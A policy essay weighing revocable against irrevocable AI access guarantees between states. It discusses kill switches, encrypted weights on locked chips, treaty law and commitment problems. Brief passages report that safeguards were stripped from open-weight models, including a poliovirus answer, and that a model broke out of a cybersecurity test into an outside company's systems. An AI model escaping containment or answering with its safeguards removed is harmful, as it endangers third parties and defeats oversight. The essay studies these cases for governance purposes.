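# Irrevocable access or the power to stop misuse: the dilemma in guarantees of access to AI

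## What an access guarantee promises and what a cutoff can reach

An access guarantee is a promise by a provider, the state or company that supplies the access, that a recipient will be able to keep using certain AI models or computing power. The recipient is the state, or the institutions within it, that will rely on this access. In exchange for lasting access to advanced AI, the recipient often accepts limits on what it builds at home.

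A state that accepts the trade might close its own programme for training advanced models and see most of its researchers move abroad. Over five years, its tax office, hospitals and power grid operators might come to rely on a foreign model. Its intelligence service could then use the model to break into a neighbour's water utility, although the agreement forbids cyberattack. Alternatively, the state could keep every term, but the provider's government starts a dispute over fishing rights and threatens to end the access unless the state gives way. Most people would want the provider to be able to stop the service in the first case but not in the second. Stopping it is technically the same act in both cases, so a provider that can cut off a state for misuse can also cut it off to coerce it.

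The break-in is misuse, which here means using the AI for a purpose the agreement forbids, such as cyberattack or weapons work. Breach means breaking any other term, for instance by training a forbidden model or passing the technology on. A cutoff is any act that ends or disables access already granted, and it is wrongful if the recipient gave no cause for it under the agreed terms. If a contract lets the provider stop the service whenever it likes, then no cutoff is wrongful in this sense, however much damage it does. Existing commercial contracts come close to that. A government order can withdraw a model from foreign customers without notice, and usually without any remedy under the contract, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how far states can protect themselves against such orders.

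### The bargain behind the promise

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) sets out a fairly complete version of the trade. Its name echoes President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States and its allies would lead a group of states bound by three commitments. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes. Those that stand to gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with states that would otherwise get little. And members would coordinate, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing, so that outsiders could not undercut the other two commitments. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burdens of regulation and of keeping dangerous systems from spreading. Recipients might choose benefits such as subsidised use of models, computing capacity reserved for running them, help in adapting them to local needs,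 and cash.

Under the plan, the group could also expel a member that broke the rules and cut off its access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe saw that this threat works only for things the group can still withhold, and warned that a recipient could "defect from the agreement but still walk away with shared assets", such as computing power and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a usable copy can run).

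*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes between sharing the resources that go into AI (computing power, data, skilled people, know-how), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the profits. How much a provider can cut off depends on what it shares. It can't switch off a cash transfer that a state has already received and spent, though it can decline to send the next one. Know-how is about as hard to take back once engineers have learned it. The dispute is over models and computing power, because the provider can share them in ways that leave it with full control or with none.

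Dennis and colleagues also explained why a leading state might want to make such an offer to a rival. States that race to deploy powerful AI may accept more risk than is good for anyone. If the leaders promise the others a share of the benefits, a lagging state may do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking the share than by running a dangerous race it will probably lose. This reasoning holds only if the lagging state believes the promise. Sharing technology may also backfire. In some models of AI competition that the report cites, it narrows the gap and so tempts a lagging state to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

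It is hard to make a promise of access credible. Dennis and colleagues pointed to foreign aid, where the United Nations has long asked rich countries for 0.7% of national income and only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that figure in 2023. No court can enforce most promises between states. A recipient that plans around shared AI and then loses it may be worse off than if nobody had promised anything, and the provider can exploit this merely by threatening a cutoff when it wants some policy changed. The recipient's outside option, meaning what it would have without the agreement, gets worse as the agreement goes on. The state in the opening case could reopen its AI programme, but its researchers are gone, and Woodward and Rogoyski noted that money alone does not buy the know-how of the leading laboratories.

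Recipients of AI access have begun to ask for guarantees. In mid-2026 Roberto Viola, the European Union's most senior official for digital policy, travelled to Washington to sign a declaration on AI supply chains. His first request was for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he went home without even an informal assurance, as Reiners reported in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026). Reiners thought European fears of deliberate American coercion were overblown, but still argued that Washington should give the guarantee because the fear drives buyers towards other suppliers.

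Washington is reluctant because sharing advanced AI with a rival on equal terms means giving up a very large advantage. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how chips might enforce promises between states, leading states would much rather offer only an assurance that their AI will not threaten anyone else's security. The same study describes the lagging states as the weaker negotiators. If that is right, the provider will usually write the first draft of any access guarantee, and the recipient should expect a cutoff clause in it. Leading powers are not the only ones that want conditions. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), written with the needs of poorer countries in view, also makes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of its three pillars.

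### Four forms of access

The agreement settles when a provider may cut a recipient off, but the provider's ability to do so depends on where the model runs and who holds the keys. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for an AI project led by the United States and its allies, offers partner states two routes to access. Their users could reach the model directly over the internet, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each partner state, which would run it there. Encryption and the delivery of chips add two more routes.

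**Hosted access** means using a model through an account while it runs on the provider's machines. The developer can close the account at once, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to. Getting access through an intermediary does not protect the recipient. In June 2026, when a US order led the developer Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, customers who used them through other companies' cloud platforms lost them at the same time. The recipient keeps the text and software the model has already produced but can no longer use the model. Rented computing power in the provider's data centres is just as easy to withdraw, and Dennis and colleagues listed this flexibility as an advantage for whoever pays for it. Hosting also gives the provider at least a chance of noticing misuse, because the recipient's requests pass through its machines.

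**Plain weights on the recipient's machines** are the opposite case. The provider hands over an unencrypted copy, which gives the recipient irrevocable access, meaning that nobody else can delete the file or stop it from working. Open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download and run, are the familiar example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible and adds that users can more easily remove the safeguards. A private transfer to one state is also irreversible, though it spreads the model less widely unless somebody leaks it. Even if the provider withdrew the legal licence of the organisation that runs the model, the file would still work.

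The weights are useless without chips, however, and large models need a lot of them. For Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski cited the developer's advice to use 64 or more AI processors linked together. A state that holds the weights but rents the processors abroad can still be cut off, by the cloud company instead of the model company. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advised states to store the weights at home with enough computing capacity to run them.

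**Encrypted weights on locked chips** sit on the recipient's premises, where the recipient can run the model but can't read or copy it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a technical guide from the leading designer of AI chips, describes how this works. The model provider ships a sealed software package and an encrypted model. The recipient starts the package on approved hardware, which produces a cryptographic proof of exactly what it is running, a step called attestation. A key-release service checks the proof and, if it is valid, sends the decryption key into a protected part of the machine.

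Whoever controls the key policy can refuse the next key. How soon the refusal takes effect depends on the design, because a machine that already has the key may go on working until it restarts. In a research prototype described in *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025), the owner of protected model components can send a signed order that takes effect immediately. The machine then erases its copy and issues a proof that it has done so. The prototype protects only small add-on parts of a model. The order also has to reach the machine, so a state that expects a cutoff could block it by disconnecting the cable, unless the machine is designed to stop when it receives no signal.

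Encryption has two further weaknesses. First, the provider can still cut off access but loses much of its ability to see how the model is used. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model provider does not get the customer's stored data or platform logs, and the customer decides which operational records anyone may keep. The provider could therefore stop misuse but would have no good way of detecting it. Second, the recipient has the machines in its own building. Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers an AI company's encrypted service, excludes attacks that need deep physical access, such as invasive probing of the chip, from what the protection covers. A business customer will rarely attempt such an attack, but a state with a good laboratory and several years might, and if it succeeded it would hold the unencrypted weights.

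**Delivered chips** leave the recipient free to run whatever model it can get. The provider can stop further shipments, but chips already in place keep working until they fail or become too slow to be worth the electricity, unless they can be shut down remotely. NVIDIA has written that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches", in answer to policymakers who want to require them. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips, designed for sale in China, allowed remote tracking and shutdown, and that NVIDIA denied it. The denial may well be true, but a recipient has no easy way to confirm it, and a suspected switch can weaken a guarantee almost as much as a real one. Operating licences, signed digital permissions that a chip would need in order to run at full speed, would openly add such a switch.

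| Form of access | Who can end it | How fast | What stays usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer, the hosting company, or a government with authority over either | At once when the company acts; within days of a government order | Past outputs only |
| Plain weights on the recipient's machines | Nobody except the recipient | Never, for the copy delivered | The whole model, given chips to run it |
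| Encrypted weights on locked chips | Whoever controls the keys | From immediately to the next restart, depending on the design | An unreadable file, unless the recipient has extracted the weights; possibly the chips, for other models |
| Delivered chips without a remote switch | Nobody except the recipient; the provider can only stop new deliveries | Over years, as the chips age | Every chip delivered, with any model the recipient holds |

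Even the irrevocable forms cover only what the recipient already has, so none of them guarantees permanent access to the best AI. The provider must act again to supply next year's model or the next shipment of chips, and no technical design can make an unwilling government do that. A state with plain weights therefore keeps a model that slowly falls behind. Woodward and Rogoyski called such trailing capability "a floor, not parity". The gap may not matter for much routine work, but it does matter for defence against attackers with newer systems.

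### Wrongful cutoff and unchecked misuse

A provider that can cut off access can go wrong in two ways. It can cut off a customer wrongfully, either deliberately, as in the fishing dispute, or by mistake, for example if it took a ministry's tests of its own network for preparations to attack someone else's. It can also fail to stop misuse because it has not noticed, doubts its evidence, or would rather keep the customer.

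A wrongful cutoff harms the recipient's hospitals and tax office, while unchecked misuse mostly harms outsiders, like the neighbour with the water utility, who may have had no part in the agreement. A provider and a recipient could therefore agree on irrevocable access that suits them both but puts outsiders at risk.

Suppose they do, and the provider hands over plain weights with enough chips to run them. The threat over fishing rights loses most of its force, since the provider can now withhold only future models and deliveries. The recipient gains this protection without relying on anyone's good faith. But the intelligence service has the same weights as the hospitals. With a switch, a provider that had overlooked the break-ins for a year could still cut off access later, and so could a new government after the old one had ignored them. Without a switch, neither can end the access, even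 with better evidence. The provider can impose sanctions or refuse the next model, which may hurt the recipient but leaves it with the tool. Removing the switch rules out wrongful cutoff, but it also means the provider can't cut off access in response to misuse for as long as the copy and the chips last.

A wrongful cutoff can be reversed only if the provider chooses to reverse it, and a state that has given up its own AI programme cannot wait long for that. Its hospitals need the model this week, so it may concede the fishing rights before the provider has cut off anything. A provider can restore a service but can never recall released weights, yet this difference is a weaker reason to keep the power to cut off access than it first appears.

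## The case for keeping the power to cut off access

Supporters of a cutoff power mainly argue that a provider can't foresee every risk when it grants access. The intelligence service in the opening case may have had no plan to break into anything when its government signed the agreement. Perhaps nobody knew yet that the model could break into a water utility's control system. An election or a coup may since have replaced the government that signed. A provider that hands over plain weights has to judge all of this correctly in advance, for as long as the copy works, while one that keeps control can decide later, once it sees what happens.

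They also argue that the power to cut off access helps hold recipients to their own promises. Courts can rarely enforce those promises, so the prospect of losing access may be the best reason a recipient has to keep them.

### From structured access to advance rules

The argument grew out of an early debate over how to release language models. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use a model through an interface the developer controls, instead of only deciding which files to publish. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered online to approved users. OpenAI treated some uses as safe, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

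Shevlane reasoned that a model is both information and a tool. The owner of a medical record can disclose some facts and withhold others, but no amount of disclosure about a model allows only the good uses. Microsoft researchers tried a compromise with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitute code online. Shevlane thought irrevocable sharing was especially risky when the effects are hard to forecast and depend on things that change later, such as what other tools exist and how willing people are to misuse them.

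O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, described how an AI model might prove dangerous after its release. Testing before release can miss a danger, and users can make a released model more capable by connecting it to other tools. In one of their invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on requests after a long period of safe use. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and journalists then discover that opposition forces are using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the earlier limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has approved beforehand, such as emergency services.

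That exemption means a provider need not choose between tolerating the break-ins and cutting off the hospitals. If the hospitals and the intelligence service have separate accounts, the provider can close the intelligence service's account and leave the hospitals' accounts open. The government could still route its spies' requests through a hospital account, so the provider would have to watch for that too.

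In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) point out that once someone downloads a copy of a model, the developer can no longer monitor or slow the copy's use, revoke access to it, update its safeguards or retire it. They also doubt that testing before the transfer can make up for this loss. Researchers have removed the safety training from the open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, so a model that passed its tests may behave differently later. Toh and Jain would still publish the weights of less capable models, because the harm anyone could do with them is limited. They argue for keeping the power to revoke access only to systems at or near the frontier.

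One objection is that this concentrates power in developers' hands. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. On this view, publishing a model lets each user use it freely but gives them no say in how others use it. Shevlane also suggested that structured access could keep AI away from governments that want it for political repression. Many people would welcome that, but a government receiving access would ask who decides what counts as repression.

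Later proposals tried to answer such worries by having developers state in advance when they would revoke access. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposed Responsible Access Policies, in which a developer would commit to granting or withdrawing particular kinds of access, for particular groups, under specified conditions. Kembery and Reed found that developers mostly made such decisions ad hoc at the time. OpenAI's framework, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. They thought that governments and industries relying on AI would need to know what access they could expect. O'Brien and colleagues likewise wanted developers to set thresholds for action, write the possible restrictions into customer contracts and plan fallback systems for users who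 lose the service.

Existing safety frameworks are a poor substitute for such rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers rely on "if-then commitments," such as adding security measures and controls on use if a model can meaningfully help novices make weapons of mass destruction. The model's capabilities trigger these commitments, regardless of the customer's conduct. A developer could therefore follow its framework fully and withdraw a model from a state that had kept every term of its guarantee. Unless the guarantee lists the discovery of a dangerous capability as a ground for cutoff, the cutoff would be wrongful.

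The triggers for cutting off access are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework that mentions removing a model from the market "as a last resort" without specifying exactly what would trigger it. Developers can also rewrite their own rules. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of these frameworks to measure undisclosed changes. A recipient should therefore want the grounds for cutoff in the agreement, where the provider can't change them alone.

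### Two treaty designs that keep the power

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Member states could keep running existing AI on monitored chips, which the draft's commentary treats as an incentive to join.

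A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, wording the draft shares with the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would surrender or permanently disable its chip-making equipment and any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Its remaining computing power would be far too little to run a model as large as Kimi K3 in the way its developer recommends.

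Scher and colleagues acknowledged that these terms go beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find in earlier treaties. They were thinking of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They also wanted the agreement to last indefinitely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) instead recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when AI development can safely go ahead. A state might find harsh exit terms easier to accept if it knew when they would end.

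A state that withdrew from the MIRI treaty could also still face what the draft calls protective actions. If there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence, a treaty member may sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Except in emergencies, the member should try sanctions and similar measures first. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues spelled out these rules because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences.

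The draft is a treaty against superintelligence, so it would need other grounds for cutoff before it could serve as a general access guarantee. Its protective actions would not cover the break-in at the water utility. It also lets one state act on its own reading of the evidence, and the Council's review may come too late to prevent a mistake. The duty to state stopping conditions is more useful as a model, because the target then knows how to end the punishment.

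Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that the United States and a small group of other democracies found a joint project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Half of the project's data centres would be on American soil. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in those data centres, in case the United States, as the strongest member, tries to take full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

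Countries outside the project would get cheap but restricted access to its models, a share of the equity, and the right to trade in AI products. To remain in good standing, they must not train very large models without permission or carry out cyberattacks or other aggression against member countries. A country that loses its good standing is shut out of all AI-related trade. Under these conditions, however, a recipient could attack a neighbour outside the project and still be in good standing.

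The voting rules offer recipients some protection. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but a decision about good standing requires both a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With the nine founders that Forethought suggests, the United States would need at least five other founders to agree before it could exclude a country over something like fishing rights.

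The kill switches could undo part of that protection. If any leader could use them alone, a quarrel between two founders might stop the service for every hospital that depends on the project. The newsletter edition of the plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, concedes that the United States might not accept the switches, and offers a variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would be better for recipients, since a single founder could remove only part of the capacity. The author has become more hesitant about the project since first writing the plan.

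### What the law already allows

If a guarantee of access is a treaty between states, leaving out a cutoff clause would not make access irrevocable in law. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (text issued by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, 1980), when one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty among many states, a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offending state, but the other parties must agree unanimously to end the treaty with that state.

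If the ban on cyberattacks is central to the agreement, the break-in at the water utility would almost certainly justify cutting off access, while a late compliance report probably would not. Access is therefore conditional by default, but only a fairly serious violation would justify ending it.

The International Court of Justice (1971) held in its advisory opinion on Namibia that a treaty's silence about termination does not exclude a right to terminate it for breach. South Africa had governed the territory under a mandate, a form of supervised administration that the League of Nations set up for former German and Ottoman lands after the First World War. The United Nations General Assembly terminated the mandate in 1966 because of South Africa's conduct. South Africa argued that the drafters had never meant mandates to be revocable, even for gross misconduct. The Court rejected this argument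 because it presumed a right to terminate for breach in all treaties, apart from certain humanitarian protections, and it held that the wrongdoer does not have to consent.

The Court also recalled an argument from the Paris Peace Conference of 1919 that closely resembles the one over AI access. Opponents of the mandates had complained that a revocable mandate did not guarantee long-term administration. The negotiators resolved this by promising that the League's Council would stay out of day-to-day government and intervene only after a fundamental breach. Supporters of a cutoff power could promise recipients of AI much the same.

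South Africa did not leave when the mandate ended. The General Assembly had no power to remove it, and the Security Council called on South Africa to withdraw by October 1969, but it stayed. A provider that has delivered plain weights would have a similar problem, because the model could keep running after the provider lawfully ended the agreement. The provider's claim to get the copy back might also be weak, because under Article 70, ending a treaty releases the parties from future duties but does not affect rights they have already acquired by carrying it out.

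The default rules also do little about a change of government, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a cutoff power. Electing a hostile leader isn't a breach. Article 62 allows a party to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Except in cases of special urgency, a party must also give three months' notice before it acts.

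Parties can write their own rules on breach into the treaty, and a provider that wants to act faster or on wider grounds than the Convention allows will have to do so. If the guarantee is a commercial contract with a developer, the Convention does not apply, and the recipient's protection depends on the contract and the national law that governs it.

### When the threat stops working

A threat to cut off access deters misuse only if the recipient expects to keep its access when it behaves, so a provider with unlimited discretion may not have the strongest deterrent.

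Some invented figures make this clearer. Suppose continued access is worth 100 to a recipient and an act of misuse would gain it 30. If misuse leads to a cutoff 60% of the time, and good behaviour never does, then misuse costs the recipient 60 on average and is a bad bet. Now suppose the provider also cuts off well-behaved recipients 40% of the time, in disputes over trade or fishing. Misuse raises the risk of a cutoff by only 20 percentage points. It now costs 20 on average and gains 30, so a recipient that cares only about its own interests will misuse the model. In general, the threat works only if

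(p − q) × V > g

where p is the chance of a cutoff after misuse, q is the chance of a cutoff despite good behaviour, V is what access is worth to the recipient, and g is what it gains from misuse. Discretion lets the provider respond to more kinds of misuse, which raises p. It also raises q if the recipient thinks the provider will use the power for other ends. Over time it may lower V as well, because a nervous recipient will line up other suppliers or rebuild its own programme, and then it has less to lose.

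Scholars of international relations have noticed the same difficulty with threats in general, which Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, calls the assurance dilemma. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to a book on coercion, Pauly argues that the steps a state takes to make its threats more credible and severe also undermine its assurance that it will hold back if the target complies. According to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of the book, strong states coerce others successfully only about a third of the time, and they often fail because the target expects punishment either way. Targets can also resist for other reasons, such as pride or domestic politics, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the missing assurance matters.

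Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested the idea more directly with a survey experiment. They asked Americans to read about a hypothetical dispute in which China makes a demand, and to judge whether China would keep contesting the US military presence even if the United States gave in. Greater Chinese power made China's assurance less credible by 0.18 to 0.28 points on the survey's scale, depending on the statistical model, while a reputation for restraint made it more credible by 0.29 to 0.35 points.

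Supporters of a cutoff power can cite this result to argue that a provider can keep that power and still be believed if it has a record of leaving compliant recipients alone. A provider with many customers has a strong reason to build that record, since each wrongful cutoff alarms the rest. Such a record plausibly helps, but the evidence is limited. It comes from members of the public judging an imaginary military dispute, and a finance ministry deciding whether to run its tax system on a foreign model may be harder to reassure.

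They also reply that a cutoff would be useful even if the threat of it failed to deter an attack, because closing the intelligence service's account would deny it that model for the next one. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the recipient expected the cutoff or could have been deterred by it, although it shrinks if the service can switch to another model of similar ability. It is probably the best argument for keeping some power to cut off access.

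Neither reply justifies unlimited discretion. To stop misuse, a provider needs the power to cut off access when misuse occurs, but being able to do so over fishing rights doesn't help. Narrow grounds for cutting off access would lower q and leave p almost unchanged. Supporters can fairly object that nobody can list every kind of misuse in advance, which is why they wanted the power. The agreement could avoid much of this problem by defining the grounds by the harm done, such as an attack on another country's essential services, whatever technique the attacker used.

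A provider could still misread the evidence or apply the definition too broadly. Its record of restraint is less reassuring than it sounds, because its government may change, just as supporters worry a recipient's may. A state that signs a ten-year guarantee may have to deal with two or three later governments in the provider's country, and each will inherit the power to cut off access, whether or not it is as restrained as its predecessor.

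## The case for access that nobody can revoke

Even without a change of government or intentions, a provider could eventually break a promise it made sincerely, because a recipient that has stopped building its own AI loses bargaining power each year.

### How a sincere promise fails

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states go to war when fighting destroys things they could have divided between them. Fearon calls part of the answer a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a deal to fighting but fail to make it because one of them would later gain by breaking it and nobody could force that state to comply.

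In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state settle the same dispute again every year. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. War is costly, so some permanent division would leave both better off than fighting. Next year, however, the rising state will be stronger, and it will demand as much as the other would rather concede than fight over. The declining state can foresee this. To reassure it, the rising state can at most concede everything at stake this year, since it has no way to deliver next year's restraint in advance. If the declining state expects to lose enough power, even that concession is too small, and it fights now, while its chances are better. Formally, it attacks if

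δw₂ − w₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where w₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, w₂ is its chance from next year on, c is what a war would cost the declining state, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much next year counts compared with this one. If next year counts almost as much as this one, the right-hand side is close to zero unless war is extremely costly, so a modest shift in power can be enough.

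In this model, each state understands the other's motives perfectly, and those motives stay the same throughout. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. A recipient of AI may likewise worry less about a cutoff than about what it will have to concede to avoid one.

The same logic applies to a state deciding whether to close its AI programme, with refusing the deal and continuing to build taking the place of fighting. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI could bring two states a combined 10 a year if they cooperated, but only 4 each if they ran separate programmes and raced. Over ten years, an even split would give each state 50, compared with 40 from racing. But once the recipient has closed its programme for a year, restarting it would bring in only 1 a year. The provider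 can then cut the recipient's share to just above 1, and the recipient will still accept. Even if the provider gives it the whole 10 in the first year, the recipient will collect only about 19 over the decade. It therefore does better to keep its programme, and each state ends up with 40.

In this example the recipient weakens itself by making the concession. Fearon discusses a similar problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to press for more. The Winter War followed. Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism operates in such cases, in preventive wars and in preemptive attacks.

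Fearon added that the problem arises only if the states can't divide the concession into small enough pieces. A recipient might therefore wind down its programme a little at a time as the promised access arrives, and stop winding down if it doesn't. This would help, but an AI programme's capability may not fall in proportion to the cuts. A laboratory that loses a third of its best researchers and chips may no longer be able to train a competitive model.

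Repeated dealings might also give the provider a reason to keep its promise. Fearon was sceptical about this where one betrayal can destroy the victim, as with two gunslingers who each fear a shot in the back, because the victim then can't retaliate. But a cutoff rarely destroys a state, and some recipients can retaliate. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, whose machines the leading chipmakers need. The commitment problem is therefore worst for recipients that have little to withhold in return.

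The provider also has reasons to want a solution. If the recipient refuses the deal, the provider loses the gains from cooperation, and a frightened rival might even attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of preemptive war, mainly because of commitment problems.

Fearon suggested that a rising state could remedy the problem by transferring some of the sources of its new strength to the other side. European powers once did something similar when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains. Irrevocable access to AI would be a transfer of this kind. In the invented example, suppose the recipient holds a model and chips that are worth 4 a year and that nobody can take away. The provider can no longer push it below 4 a year, so even if the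 even split lasts only one year, the recipient collects 41 over the decade, slightly more than its own programme would bring. However, the model and chips have to hold their value. If they brought only 3 a year after the first year, the recipient would collect at most 37, even if it received the whole 10 in the first year, and would again refuse.

### What recipients have asked for

On 3 June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, presented a package of laws and plans to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. "We want to make sure that nobody has a kill switch," Virkkunen said, according to Xpert.Digital, an industry blog. Europe relies on suppliers outside the EU for over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure, according to the prepared speech in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner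 Jørgensen*. One of the planned laws would sort cloud and AI services for the public sector into four levels of sovereignty, using criteria such as where the infrastructure is and who controls the software supply chain.

Nine days later the US government ordered the June shutdown of two Anthropic models. Virkkunen responded that Europe was "not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). At that month's G7 summit, Europe and the United States discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced models. Reiners wrote that US controls on those models had only tightened by October.

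The EU had something to offer in return when its official Roberto Viola asked Washington for guaranteed access to chips and models. It was joining Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, and under its trade agreement with the United States it was set to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, according to Euronews (2026). Washington also gave some assurances. France dropped its objections to Pax Silica after receiving informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips, as Reiners reported. But the EU got no assurance on access. When the United States lifted its June order, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that the alliance was meeting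 new opposition in Europe.

Recipients want different things. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in decisions about controlling the technology, "rather than having something that gets imposed." He was asking for a say in how a provider uses its power, which would leave that power in place. Viola wanted a firmer promise, but a promise from Washington would still have had Fearon's problem. Only Virkkunen's aim would remove the provider's power to cut off access, and the package pursues it mainly by building up European suppliers, without asking the United States to give up anything.

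### Open weights

Open weights give a state irrevocable access without any promise from a provider. A nervous European government can already download Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, which Reiners thought might be irresistible. Washington's refusal to guarantee access to American models may therefore lead Europeans to models that nobody can cut off and no provider can monitor.

The drawback is that everyone else gets the model too, and can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, noted that removing them sometimes takes only minutes. In one demonstration, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus, saying the aim was to start a pandemic, and the model answered. But MacCarthy also noted that people can strip the safeguards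 from closed models, by training them further or by using their outputs to train a copy. If a customer does this through an account, though, the provider can at least close the account.

A developer can lower the risk by first offering the model through accounts and releasing the weights later, once the model has a track record. Meta's experience in 2026 shows why this delay might be useful. In July, the company made Muse Spark 1.1 generally available but withheld the weights. On 5 August, it disclosed that the model had got into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, after a testing contractor failed to isolate it from the internet. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and still had time to act on the incident before doing so. MacCarthy argued that the new version should have to pass the same tests as a closed model. However, the US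 government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models.

Staging only postpones the irreversible step, and people disagree about what a government could do if a published model later proved dangerous. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks a ban would be useless because copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy thinks a ban could work fairly well, since most users get their models from a few download sites and run them on a few large clouds, and governments can regulate both. A ban may work on companies and ordinary users, but MacCarthy conceded that American law can't easily reach facilities abroad. The clearest example is a state with a stored copy in its own data centre, so a ban would hardly affect the intelligence service that broke into the water utility.

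Open weights are also less secure for the recipient than they look, because the recipient depends on developers to keep publishing new models. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) expected security agencies to press for an end to such releases once open models became dangerous enough. They estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by three months to more than six, depending on the capability, and warned that the gap could grow if releases stopped. Some licences also restrict use. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, prohibits most military applications. A state could ignore such a term and still keep the weights, but a defence ministry may not want plans that depend on breaking a licence.

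### A model that its users own

Abecassis and colleagues proposed that mid-sized economies build advanced models together. Otherwise, they argued, such countries must either adopt American or Chinese systems and become dependent, or hold back and become weak. They compared four strategies: importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing national companies and forming a multinational partnership. They concluded that only the partnership could keep up with the leaders and protect its members' sovereignty at a bearable cost. The members would pool their chips, researchers and data, and each would have guaranteed access to the resulting models.

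This avoids the commitment problem because the members keep building models. Their engineers know how to train them, so the members' outside option doesn't weaken over time as a recipient's does.

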